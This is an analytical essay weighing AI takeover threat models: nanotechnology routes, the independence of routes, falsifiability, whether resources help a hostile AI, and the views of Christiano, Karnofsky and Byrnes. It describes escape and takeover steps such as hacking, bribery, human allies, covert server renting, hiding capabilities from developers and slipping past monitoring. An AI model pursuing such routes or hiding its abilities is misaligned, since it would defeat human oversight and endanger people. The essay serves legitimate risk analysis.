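Ricón accepts a mild form of Vingean uncertainty but rejects the strong form, which holds that people can't even imagine the kinds of action a superintelligence would take. A standard illustration of the strong form is that someone in the tenth century who tried to list every way to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning, and might not have understood an air conditioner on seeing one.

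Ricón replies in Nintil that the illustration works only because people in the tenth century didn't know the relevant physics. We roughly know the laws of physics, so he thinks an AI is very unlikely to find large regularities that nobody suspected. An AI's detailed reasoning might be alien to us, but he expects its main steps to be recognisable. It would try to protect itself and gather resources, first by hacking, bribery and impersonation over the internet. Later it would need some way to give people orders, and perhaps robots.

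He also thinks some writers overestimate how well any mind could predict the world. No intelligence can predict the toss of a perfectly balanced coin. He quotes an imagined plan in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a carefully heated room and, through a series of apparent accidents, causes a civil war in Brazil. He is very sceptical that anyone could model the world accurately enough to do that on purpose.

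But knowing the rules doesn't prevent surprises, as chess shows. Ricón concedes this for software. In 2021, researchers analysed an attack on phones that used the Pegasus spyware. The attackers had exploited an old image format, handled by the code that reads PDF files, to build a small computer inside the phone. The attack broke no law of physics, and people had written all the code it exploited. Ricón expects more surprises like this wherever an attacker can easily simulate a system or where causes lead reliably to effects, but not in politics or social manipulation.

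It is useful to divide the steps of a takeover plot by how easily an AI could test them privately. An AI trying to break out of a computer could test millions of ideas this way, so readers should expect it to find methods that no author would. Persuading a stranger is harder to rehearse. Nanotechnology is the hardest step to classify, because the laws that govern molecules are well known, but using them to work out what a new molecular machine would do can take more computation than anyone has.

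### The nanotechnology step

In the 2008 version of the story, the mixed proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts outside instructions, possibly as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has nanotechnology that can copy itself. "AGI Ruin" ends the process with what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and build themselves from elements in the air. He appears to have coined the phrase around 2021.

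The nearest real research was an attempt to build diamond-like structures by placing molecules precisely with a fine mechanical tip. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, following earlier ideas of the engineer Eric Drexler, led a project on this in the 2000s called the Nanofactory Collaboration. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all the work was theoretical. In one set of simulations, a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five with a germanium tip, usually because the atoms came away again with the tool. With a silicon tip it always failed. A later, more detailed simulation gave better results.

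Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental group to join. The team worked on diamond for ten months, obtained a few poor images of the surface, and switched to silicon, where they had more success. The collaboration seems to have faded out in the early 2010s without placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Moriarty said in 2023 that the world was a very long way from anything like Yudkowsky's scenario. Nobody had yet used such a tip to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

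This history is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because a much more capable mind with better tools might succeed at a hard task where a small, poorly funded project failed. But it does show that specialists can work out a design carefully on paper and then meet a practical obstacle that the theory did not reveal. Someone writing a takeover story is in a worse position than those specialists. Yudkowsky himself guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

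A more general objection is that nobody, however intelligent, could design such machinery without repeated experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics are known, but for most molecules no computer can solve them exactly, so chemists use approximations. The more accurate methods soon require too much computing as molecules get larger. With one standard method, the work grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much computing. Faster methods can have errors larger than the energy differences that decide whether a reaction happens. A designer who can't calculate the result has to find it by experiment.

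If the critics are right that the AI would need repeated experiments, its speed of thought helps it much less. The 2008 chapter mentions laboratories that promise delivery in 72 hours. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would experience that wait as more than eight thousand years, but the vials would not arrive any sooner. If the design took fifty rounds of testing, the deliveries alone would take five months. The AI would also need money for fifty orders and a helper who stayed willing and quiet, and each order would give someone a chance to become suspicious. A story with repeated experiments would therefore no longer describe a fast takeover by an AI that has almost nothing.

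Yudkowsky answers in "AGI Ruin" with a sarcastic aside about AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence. He recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and remarks, on MIRI's page, that one hears less of this objection now. He has a point, because the critics argued from the difficulty of an exact solution, and a good approximation turned out to be enough.

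AlphaFold is strong evidence against the claim that protein folding is intractable, but only weak evidence against the claim that new molecular machinery needs testing. It learned from a large collection of protein structures that scientists had already determined in the laboratory, and no such collection exists for machines that nobody has built. Proteins also consist of a small set of standard parts, and you can know a protein's shape without knowing everything it will do among other molecules.

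Other defenders argue that a clever designer could work around its ignorance. An engineer can't predict the turbulence inside a water pipe but can still predict that water will come out of the tap. An AI might likewise choose only designs whose unpredictable details don't matter, or send off thousands of variants at once and see which ones work. Critics reply that engineers usually found such designs by experimenting, as they did with the transistor. Neither side can show how much experience a much better reasoner could do without. I think success at the first attempt is unlikely, and success after months of work with a real laboratory is considerably more likely.

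### Ten routes, or one route ten times

Defenders often say that none of this matters much, because nanotechnology is only one example. Sable manages without it for years. An AI with many routes to victory doesn't need any particular one to be likely.

Several routes that are each unlikely to work can together give an AI a substantial chance of success. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one works is about 40%.

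Now suppose that every route depends on the same doubtful ability, such as designing complicated things that work the first time. If there is a 5% chance that the AI has this ability, and every route works if it does, then each route still has a 5% chance of working. But they all succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one works is also 5%. The table gives some cases in between, all with a 5% overall chance for each route.

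| Chance that the AI has the shared ability | Chance of each route working if it does | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | about 10% |
| 20% | 25% | about 19% |
| 50% | 10% | about 33% |
| 100% | 5% | about 40% |

The total can never exceed the number in the first column. Adding an eleventh route that depends on the same ability won't persuade someone who doubts the AI would have that ability.

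The routes in "AGI Ruin" overlap. The starting points on MIRI's page are variations on perhaps three abilities: designing molecular machines, breaking into computers and manipulating people. Improving an AI might count as a fourth.

Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he means a "sufficiently powerful" mind, which has these abilities by assumption. That assumption corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the ability is certain and extra routes help most. It also makes the claim less informative. A superintelligence could still need experiments. If "sufficiently powerful" means a mind that doesn't need them, it is still in doubt whether anyone will build one.

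The 40% figure also assumes that the AI gets to try all ten routes, but an AI that starts with almost nothing may get only one attempt. If there is a 50% chance after each failure that somebody notices and stops it for good, its chance of success falls from about 40% to under 10%, even if the routes are fully independent.

Nanotechnology is also hard to replace in these plots because it both defeats humanity and frees the AI from depending on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips. An AI that wiped out the workforce with some other weapon would soon lose its power supply. Sable avoids this by spending years making itself useful and acquiring robots. That is a plausible alternative, but it requires the AI to build or capture much of an economy before it can win, and an AI doing that no longer has almost nothing.

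### Whether anything could count against the stories

If defenders can always propose another route when critics refute one, it is fair to ask what evidence could show the defenders to be wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no evidence could disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses parables where it should have evidence, and that a third of it is the story of Sable.

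Barnett and colleagues mainly criticize the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that training gives AIs strange preferences that won't match ours. They object that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

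A reader might accept all of that and still believe that a superintelligence could win if it tried. But the same charge applies to the premise that an AI would win from nothing. The only decisive test of that premise would be to let a superintelligence try, because the failure of a particular plan wouldn't refute it, and neither would the failure of a particular AI, which may not have been powerful enough.

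One comment below Barnett and colleagues' essay replies that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Logical arguments are legitimate, but they show only what follows from their premises. The premise that an AI would win from nothing is a claim about laboratories, computers and people, which logic alone can't establish.

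People rarely, if ever, catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and the essay also counts this against the theory. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a commenter signing as S.K. answers that AIs may not bother to try unless they know they could escape or take over. This is reasonable, and it means that good behaviour by weak AIs is little evidence about whether a strong one would win. It also means that one more observation that might have counted against the theory no longer does.

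Some defenders say that endings are easier to predict than the events that lead to them. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly have decayed within an hour, though nobody can say in which minute. This is a fair example, but physicists are confident about it because they have watched a great many atoms decay. A theory that predicts an ending also usually predicts some of the earlier events. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky next month.

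The best reply I have found is that the charge applies to both sides. Evidence can decide between two theories only where they predict different things. Suppose a believer and a sceptic both expect AIs to become steadily more capable and to do mostly as they are told for the next few years. They disagree only about what a superintelligence could do after that. Nothing in those years will refute either of them. The sceptic's claim that people would stop a superintelligence is as untested as the claim that they wouldn't.

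This refutes the idea that a reader should reject the stories because nobody can test them. It doesn't make the stories more credible, and it makes near certainty on either side harder to defend. This applies especially to Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that if anyone builds such an AI, everyone dies.

The two sides could also look harder for disagreements about the near future. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long middle range of power, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Barnett and colleagues put Microsoft in that range today, since nobody can simply switch it off and it can't take over the world. If they are right, AIs should attempt small parts of a takeover plot, and often fail, well before any AI could carry out a whole one.

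Researchers could also test individual steps in a controlled setting. For the nanotechnology step, they could count how many rounds of laboratory work an AI needs before a new molecular device works as intended. If better models reduced that number from fifty to two or three, the 2008 story would become more plausible. If the number hardly changed while the models improved greatly at everything else, the critics would have good evidence that intelligence cannot replace experiments.

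## Whether more resources always make a takeover easier

A story may convince a reader that an AI would win from almost nothing, but the reader still needs the monotonicity premise to learn anything from it about a rich AI. The premise is that extra resources, all else equal, never hurt. The case for it is that an AI can ignore resources that don't help. Suppose an AI has a plan that needs almost nothing and has a 30% chance of working (an invented figure), and somebody then gives the AI a billion dollars and a datacentre. It can leave the money in the bank and the machines idle and carry out the old plan with the same 30% chance, so it will use the new assets only if they offer something better.

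This argument assumes that the AI can tell which assets would help it, which is easy to believe of a superintelligence. It also assumes that everyone else behaves as they would have if the AI had stayed poor. The argument holds when nobody reacts, because a secret fortune can't hurt an AI that is free to ignore it. A very fast plan also leaves little time for a reaction, and the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario needs only about a week. But people may notice a billion dollars even if the AI never spends it.

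### An option that leaves its owner worse off

In simple models of a market, a shopper cares only about what she chooses, so one more item on the shelf can't hurt her. Games are different, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, because each player also cares about what the others do. The others may act differently once they know a player has a new option, even if that player never uses it.

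A standard example is the trust game. A lender can put $100 into a borrower's business, which will turn it into $300. If the borrower has to hand back half, the lender gets $150 for her $100, so she lends, and the borrower makes $150. If he also has the option of keeping all $300, he does better by keeping it than by sharing it. The lender foresees this and doesn't lend, so the extra option costs him $150. Deciding not to use the option won't help him unless the lender believes he won't use it.

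An AI's assets could harm it in the same way. A company might leave a model that can only print answers unsupervised overnight, but monitor everything it does once it controls a bank account.

Resources can't backfire like this in a pure conflict, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Let A be the set of plans open to the AI and H the set of responses open to people. Let p(a, h) be the chance of a takeover when the AI follows plan a and people respond with h. The best chance that the AI can guarantee itself is

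v(A) = max over a in A of [ min over h in H of p(a, h) ].

For each plan, people pick the response that is worst for the AI, and the AI picks the plan whose worst case is least bad. New resources add plans to the set A, and adding plans can't lower the maximum, so v(A) can't fall. Since people already choose the worst response to each plan, they can't respond more harshly when the AI gains resources.

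In practice, people don't use all their defences against every AI, because strict defences cost money and most people want AI to be useful. An AI with more resources may provoke them into using the defences they had held back. The table gives made-up probabilities of a takeover by the same AI.

| | Light monitoring | Strict monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no starting resources | 10% | 4% |
| Large starting resources | 30% | 5% |

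More resources raise the AI's chance of a takeover in both columns. But suppose the company pays for strict monitoring only when that cuts the chance by at least ten percentage points. Against the AI with almost nothing, monitoring would cut it by six points, so the company doesn't pay and the AI has a 10% chance. Against the AI with large resources, monitoring would cut it by 25 points, so the company pays and the AI has a 5% chance, half that of the AI with almost nothing.

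Strictly speaking, this example doesn't contradict the premise, because the premise compares AIs in the same surroundings, and monitoring is part of the surroundings e in W(c, r, e). But if a real AI is monitored because it has large resources, a reader can't hold the monitoring fixed when judging whether those resources make a takeover easier.

How strongly people would react is uncertain. Large assets make a better target. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that if AIs were obviously trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. They couldn't do this to an AI running on a single rented computer. But wealth can also protect an AI, as paying customers protect Sable. The reaction probably matters most when an AI has enough resources to attract attention but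 not yet enough to resist.

### Richer AIs may also be weaker or more content

Companies tend to give an AI computing power and access as soon as it is useful, which may be long before it is superintelligent. The first AIs with large resources would then be less capable than the AI in the stories. Real AIs with more resources might even be less dangerous than those with fewer, although taking resources away from any one of them would not make a takeover easier for it.

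A rich AI may also have less reason to attempt a takeover. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation with people at S. If its chance of winning is p, an attempt is worth 100p to it, so it tries only if p is greater than S/100.

An AI with almost nothing might value cooperation at 20, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it has a 25% chance of success, it tries, because an attempt is worth 25. Large resources would double its chance to 50%, but they would also raise the value of cooperation to 60, since people would pay it well and let it pursue some of its own projects. It would then not try, because an attempt would be worth only 50. The monotonicity premise is true in this example, yet the chance of a takeover falls from 25% to zero.

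This result depends on the AI's aims being modest enough for people to satisfy a good part of them. If an AI wants to use most of the matter within reach, cooperation might be worth 1 to it, and it would attempt a takeover with either set of resources. It might also wait, as Karnofsky suggests when he compares hostile AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they see a real chance of victory. A rich AI that behaves well may therefore be satisfied with cooperation or waiting for a better chance, and its behaviour alone may not show which.

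### Christiano accepts the conditional and doubts the case

In June 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded to "AGI Ruin" with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It lists nineteen agreements and then his disagreements, which he says he mostly states without argument. Two of the items seem at first to conflict.

Christiano's eleventh agreement with Yudkowsky is that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. His second disagreement is with Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that easily builds nanotechnology and overpowers everyone after a single failure. Christiano says this would happen if somebody were "magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI" and failed to align it, but he thinks it very unlikely in the real world. He expects that by the time any AI could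 do this, other AIs will already have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research and development.

The two items are consistent because the first is a conditional. Christiano accepts that people would lose to such an AI, but doubts that one will appear while the rest of the world is still much as it is today. In the terms of the a fortiori argument, he gives W a high value for a superintelligence in today's surroundings, but thinks that a superintelligence will probably never exist in those surroundings. A more gripping story about the server farm would not change his disagreement, since he already accepts that people would lose.

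He expects weaker AIs to come first because he expects progress to be gradual. In his view, AIs will improve AI much as human researchers do, and will get steadily better at it. Along the way, they will contribute to other fields, including alignment research. He doesn't expect a threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself and far surpasses all others.

Christiano's third disagreement concerns AIs that hide what they can do. Developers train AIs to produce impressive results, and training adjusts a model towards whatever produced them. A model that deliberately underperforms will tend to lose out to one that doesn't. So he expects people to see something slightly less impressive than nanotechnology before any AI can build nanotechnology.

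In the later story, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to. It holds back for one night, on a problem that has defeated everyone else, so the training pressure has little time to affect it. An AI that hid its abilities through months of training would face much more of that pressure, so the argument is stronger against a long deception than against a sudden gain in ability followed by a quick escape.

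Christiano also explains how earlier AIs could make the world safer. Aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and consume the "free energy" (opportunities that nobody has taken yet) that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For example, a later AI can't break into a bank through software flaws that a security AI has already repaired, or get rich from pricing errors that AI traders have already exploited.

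A shortage of unclaimed opportunities affects a penniless AI more than a rich one. An AI with its own money and machines can do without such opportunities for a while, but an AI that starts with almost nothing depends on them from the first day. So resources matter more in the world Christiano expects than they do in the stories, and we may not be able to infer much about the rich AI's chance of taking over from the penniless one's.

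Christiano still worries about AI. His first point of agreement with Yudkowsky is that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and he thinks this could well look like an abrupt coup. He also calls it wishful thinking to look at a story of disaster and say "we wouldn't let that happen". His second disagreement, in which he doubts Yudkowsky's scenario, offers little comfort, because one of his two reasons is that less impressive AIs might kill everybody first.

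The time available also limits how much the earlier AIs could help. Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that this takes only months. Companies and governments often need longer than that to replace old software. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that gradual progress could still end in a jump. AIs might improve predictably until they can do research on their own, then become superintelligent so quickly that people have trouble stopping between the two. The earlier AIs would exist, as Christiano expects, but might not have had time to use up much of the free energy.

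### A world with few AIs

If aligned AIs make the world safer by taking up opportunities, a world with hardly any AIs leaves more of those opportunities open. Most of Karnofsky's essay concerns enormous numbers of human-level AIs, but in an appendix he considers what would happen if people deliberately restricted human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. He thinks this world would in many ways be even more dangerous.

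He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Once human-level AI exists, anyone who can buy or rent a lot of computing power can create many AIs, which can earn money and do research that lead to more AIs. When there are few AIs, that computing power is still being used for something less valuable, whereas in a world full of AIs, much of it is already taken and its price reflects what AIs can earn with it.

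In a scenario Karnofsky describes, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few human allies, and starts earning money. It then acquires more server space until its allies are running a huge number of AIs for it. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for automated trading. An AI might also pose as a customer itself, since renting servers generally doesn't require anyone to appear in person.

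This is a minimal-asset story, but it assumes much less capability than the stories of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The AI has roughly human skills and a talent for finding security holes. It grows because an AI could earn far more with computing power than that power costs. The monotonicity premise concerns only the AI's own starting resources, so it allows for a world where nearly all AIs are poor and each of them has a better chance than it would have among richer rivals.

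Whether a world already full of AIs is safer depends on whether those AIs are aligned. Christiano's argument is about aligned AIs, which take up opportunities and use them on people's behalf. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs consistently turn out hostile and coordinate with one another, and in that case he thinks a balance of power between companies or governments wouldn't help. The danger would depend on how many AIs there were, and what they controlled, compared with people. Hostile AIs that filled every datacentre would leave a new AI no resources to seize, but people would hardly be safer.

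The scarce-AI case is also doubtful as a prediction. People who had managed to restrict human-level AI to a small fraction of the world's computing power would probably monitor the rest, looking for things like a sudden order for ten thousand chips from an unknown trading firm. Karnofsky's scenario is most plausible if the restriction is voluntary, with a few cautious companies holding back while the server market carries on as before. Limits on AI would then need some way to track large purchases of computing power, since otherwise they might leave one escaped AI with little competition.

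### A superintelligence that needs only a few chips

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, rejects the assumption that weaker AIs will use up these opportunities first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a superintelligence with little hardware and no warning. He says that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him. They expect large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, to improve smoothly until they become superintelligent. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never become superintelligent, but a different kind of AI will.

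His argument starts with the human brain. People invented farming, science and space rockets with the same brain design, which is simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. He concludes that there must be a fairly simple learning algorithm that produces general intelligence, one that nobody has discovered yet and that LLMs lack. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that an AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. That would be about a thousandth of the computing that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten datacentre chips, which are still cheap and almost impossible to track.

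Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work to make it superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario based on LLMs, puts the figure at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the change to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out it happening in a single training run.

His reason is that LLMs get most of their power by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no obvious way to get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. He thinks anything that could keep such an AI from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from being useful at all, so its developers would have already solved the hard problems by the time anyone found it useful.

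If so, the AI probably won't be a commercial product before it becomes dangerous. Its developers won't need revenue to pay for huge datacentres, and their engineers will gain more from improving the model than from selling an early version. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still testing it. His "central expectation" is that a strong superintelligence will escape onto the internet in a world otherwise much like today's.

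Byrnes treats the minimal-asset story as a forecast. Others who tell such stories can argue that a real AI would have more resources than the one in the story and would do at least as well. Byrnes expects the real AI to have about as little as the one in the story, so he doesn't need the a fortiori argument or the monotonicity premise. Christiano's objection that the case won't arise becomes the main point at issue, because a forecast, unlike a lower bound, is wrong if the case doesn't arise.

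Byrnes's forecast also removes one way that an AI's lack of resources might protect people. He thinks it would help only slightly for governments to know where all the giant datacentres are and what code they run, since tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train a superintelligence. An AI on a few chips would escape the monitoring that a company's largest models attract.

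Byrnes replies to Christiano that the amount of free energy depends on who is looking for it. A market with no easy profits left for a human trader or a mediocre AI may still offer many to a superintelligence. Even if mediocre AIs had spent five years spreading across the world's chips, he thinks a superintelligence could still outbid or crush them all when it arrived. He thinks the same would be true if there were three or five steps between today's world and superintelligence, because at least one of them would open up enough new opportunities for an AI to overpower everything that came before.

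This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that merely having other AIs around would be enough to prevent a takeover. It is weaker against defences that last, because even a superintelligence can't use a security flaw that has been repaired, although it may find another. The reply also assumes that AI capabilities will advance in large steps. If they advanced in a hundred small ones, each new AI would meet rivals almost as capable as itself. Byrnes finds progress that gradual implausible, so the reply depends mostly on his prediction that the new kind of AI will improve very suddenly.

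In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that even if a new kind of AI replaces LLMs, people will first have a weaker and less efficient version of it, and will make up for its faults with enormous amounts of computing power. He expects somebody to use a large cluster to train an AI that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

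Greenblatt doubts that a simple idea must be quick to perfect. A guide of about thirty pages could cover the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. He also thinks developers would combine a brain-like algorithm with imitation of human text, because that would give useful results sooner. He expects this to lengthen the period in which the AI was valuable but not yet superintelligent.

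The two also draw different lessons from games. Byrnes points out that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player was hard, but making it strongly superhuman took very little extra work. Greenblatt replies that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman. At a factor of 300, a lone team with ten chips would have to find 3,000 chips or wait.

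Byrnes answers that older Go programs correspond to LLMs, and AlphaZero and its immediate predecessors to the new kind of AI. On that comparison, the long climb through the human range has already happened, and the new AI would quickly overtake LLMs. Greenblatt accepts the comparison for the sake of argument but concludes that LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and that the new AI would then beat the best people over a year or two, using vast computing power. That change would be fast, but it wouldn't start with few resources.

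Other commenters disagree about whether a partial copy of the brain's algorithm would work. One suggests that it should already do something, because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the algorithm must consist of many separate improvements. Another replies that people developed the modern steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

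The brain is good evidence that general intelligence can run on modest hardware, but it is much weaker evidence about the order in which people will discover things, which Byrnes's forecast depends on. The history of computing mostly supports Greenblatt, because large, expensive versions of a machine have usually come before small, cheap ones. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, and his examples of exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

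His forecast is also hard to check in advance. He expects the new kind of AI to look like an obscure research topic until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so its present obscurity is consistent with his forecast but isn't evidence for it. His claim that LLMs will never become superintelligent is easier to test, and he wrote in 2025 that the answer would probably come quite soon. Even if he is right about LLMs, the new kind of AI could still appear first on an enormous cluster owned by a large company, and it would then start with far more resources than the AI in the stories.

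## The reverse argument: human-level ability with large resources

The AIs in Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* have roughly the abilities of a skilled person working remotely from a computer. They have no superhuman ability to invent or persuade, but there are hundreds of millions of them, running on computers that people built and paid for. Karnofsky argues that they could still kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks only what would happen if they tried, not why they would want to.

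He summarises the older argument, Bostrom's list of superpowers, and expects it to convince many readers. The argument from numbers is for those who doubt that any AI will have such powers, and it relies instead on a quantity that people can try to calculate.

### Three hundred million years of work

Training an AI takes an enormous amount of computation, but running a finished copy takes far less. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. When training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies.

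Karnofsky takes his figures from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations (a 1 followed by thirty zeros) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing that went into training could then run a single copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work by one copy. A developer could get the same amount of work by running about 300 million copies for a year each. The number of copies the training machines could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took three months, they could run 1.2 billion copies at once and do the same total work in that time.

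Karnofsky points out that several hundred million workers would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He treats this as a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Their number might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky made these assumptions in 2022 about a human-level AI arriving around 2036. He calls the exercise a way of setting bounds, not a literal prediction. He chose values that fit an early arrival. For example, he assumed that running the AI would take about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. He says that using the report's central values for everything would give even more copies.

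### The sum with newer figures

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for Elon Musk's company xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Larger runs may have taken place since then without a published estimate. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run one copy, the computation used to train Grok 4 could support 5 × 10^12 seconds of work, or about 160,000 years. That is enough to run 160,000 copies for a year. This workforce would be the size of one very large company's, and 1/2,000 the size of the one Karnofsky described.

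So the size of the workforce depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train the first human-level AI. If somebody trained one with no more computing than Grok 4 used, its developer could not fill the world with copies using that hardware alone, unless each copy needed very little computing to run. The new figure doesn't refute Karnofsky's, because he had a different AI in mind and 10^14 is not a measurement of the computing Grok 4 needs to run. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued from 2025, training runs would reach 10^30 operations in a little under five years, well before 2036.

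Developers also have more hardware than a single training run requires. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated for Epoch AI how many people's worth of work OpenAI's machines could do. They counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and put the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 19 trillion a day. They then asked how many tokens equal a day of human work, and answered in two ways:

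- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis GPT-5 does the work of about 80 million people.
- On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and a million tokens for something that takes a person an hour. On that basis it does the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

Combining the two, they settled on about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. They also tried a method closer to Karnofsky's, dividing OpenAI's computing power by a human brain's, and got only about 100,000. They assumed that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 would give about a million.

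None of these workers can fully replace a person. Epoch AI's count covers only tasks that AIs can already do, while Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs that can do nearly everything a remote worker can. But the amount of hardware is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the chips now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

Larger training runs might not bring many more copies. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text, while producing a token takes about two per parameter. The computing used in training could therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the training text contains, whatever the size of the model.

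Suppose the training text has 30 trillion tokens. The computing used for training would then be enough to produce 90 trillion. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens a day for 250 days a year uses 60 million a year, so 90 trillion tokens would be 1.5 million years of human work. At the rates from the METR tasks, it would be between 45,000 and 450,000 years. Karnofsky's 300 million years would require about 200 times as much training text, even at 240,000 tokens a day, and people may not have written that much. Developers might avoid this limit by having models learn from their own attempts at problems, but then the rule of thumb no longer holds.

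Ricón raises a different problem in Nintil, that Karnofsky counts operations but ignores memory. Ricón's example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that takes up 350 gigabytes. Its developers supposedly trained it on 1,024 chips with up to 32 gigabytes each, which together could hold only about 90 copies. Even if better engineering multiplied that by a hundred, the total would be 9,000 copies, far short of hundreds of millions.

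This is a good reason to distrust the simple division, but it probably exaggerates the shortage. One copy loaded into memory can work on many conversations at once, so 90 loaded copies could do the work of far more than 90 people. The Epoch AI estimate also draws partly on ChatGPT's actual traffic, about 4 billion messages a day, which existing machines already handle within their memory limits.

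### From a large workforce to a takeover

Karnofsky's main argument that such a workforce could win is an analogy. He thinks we should worry if a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and that AIs without bodies would be in much the same position as those humans.

He expects companies to create most of the AIs, because it is profitable. But these AIs would run on other people's servers, so before they could fight openly they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run computers and factories. Human allies could buy the land and rent the servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property. Or the AIs inside a company could pretend to be earning profits while they used its machines for their own plans. If armies had already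 put AIs in charge of drones, the AIs might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

Once an AI headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. They might know that the AIs there were gathering resources and behaving badly, but not how large the threat was.

The plan requires no new science. People already run front companies, bribe officials and falsify reports, so readers don't have to guess whether these things are possible, as they do with molecular machinery. It is doubtful whether AIs could do all of this on a very large scale without anyone stopping them. A plot with millions of participants has millions of chances to go wrong, and Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, though he thinks these wouldn't lead the world to give up AI.

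### Which cases each argument covers

The argument from numbers is also an a fortiori argument. It starts with AIs of human-level capability and concludes that more capable ones would do at least as well. Let c₀ be human-level capability, c₁ any higher capability, and r₁ the large resources that Karnofsky describes. Karnofsky claims that W(c₀, r₁, e), the chance that such AIs would take over if they tried, is high. If greater capability never lowers this chance, then W(c₁, r₁, e) is at least as high. A minimal-asset story starts instead with minimal resources and concludes that an AI with more resources would do at least as well.

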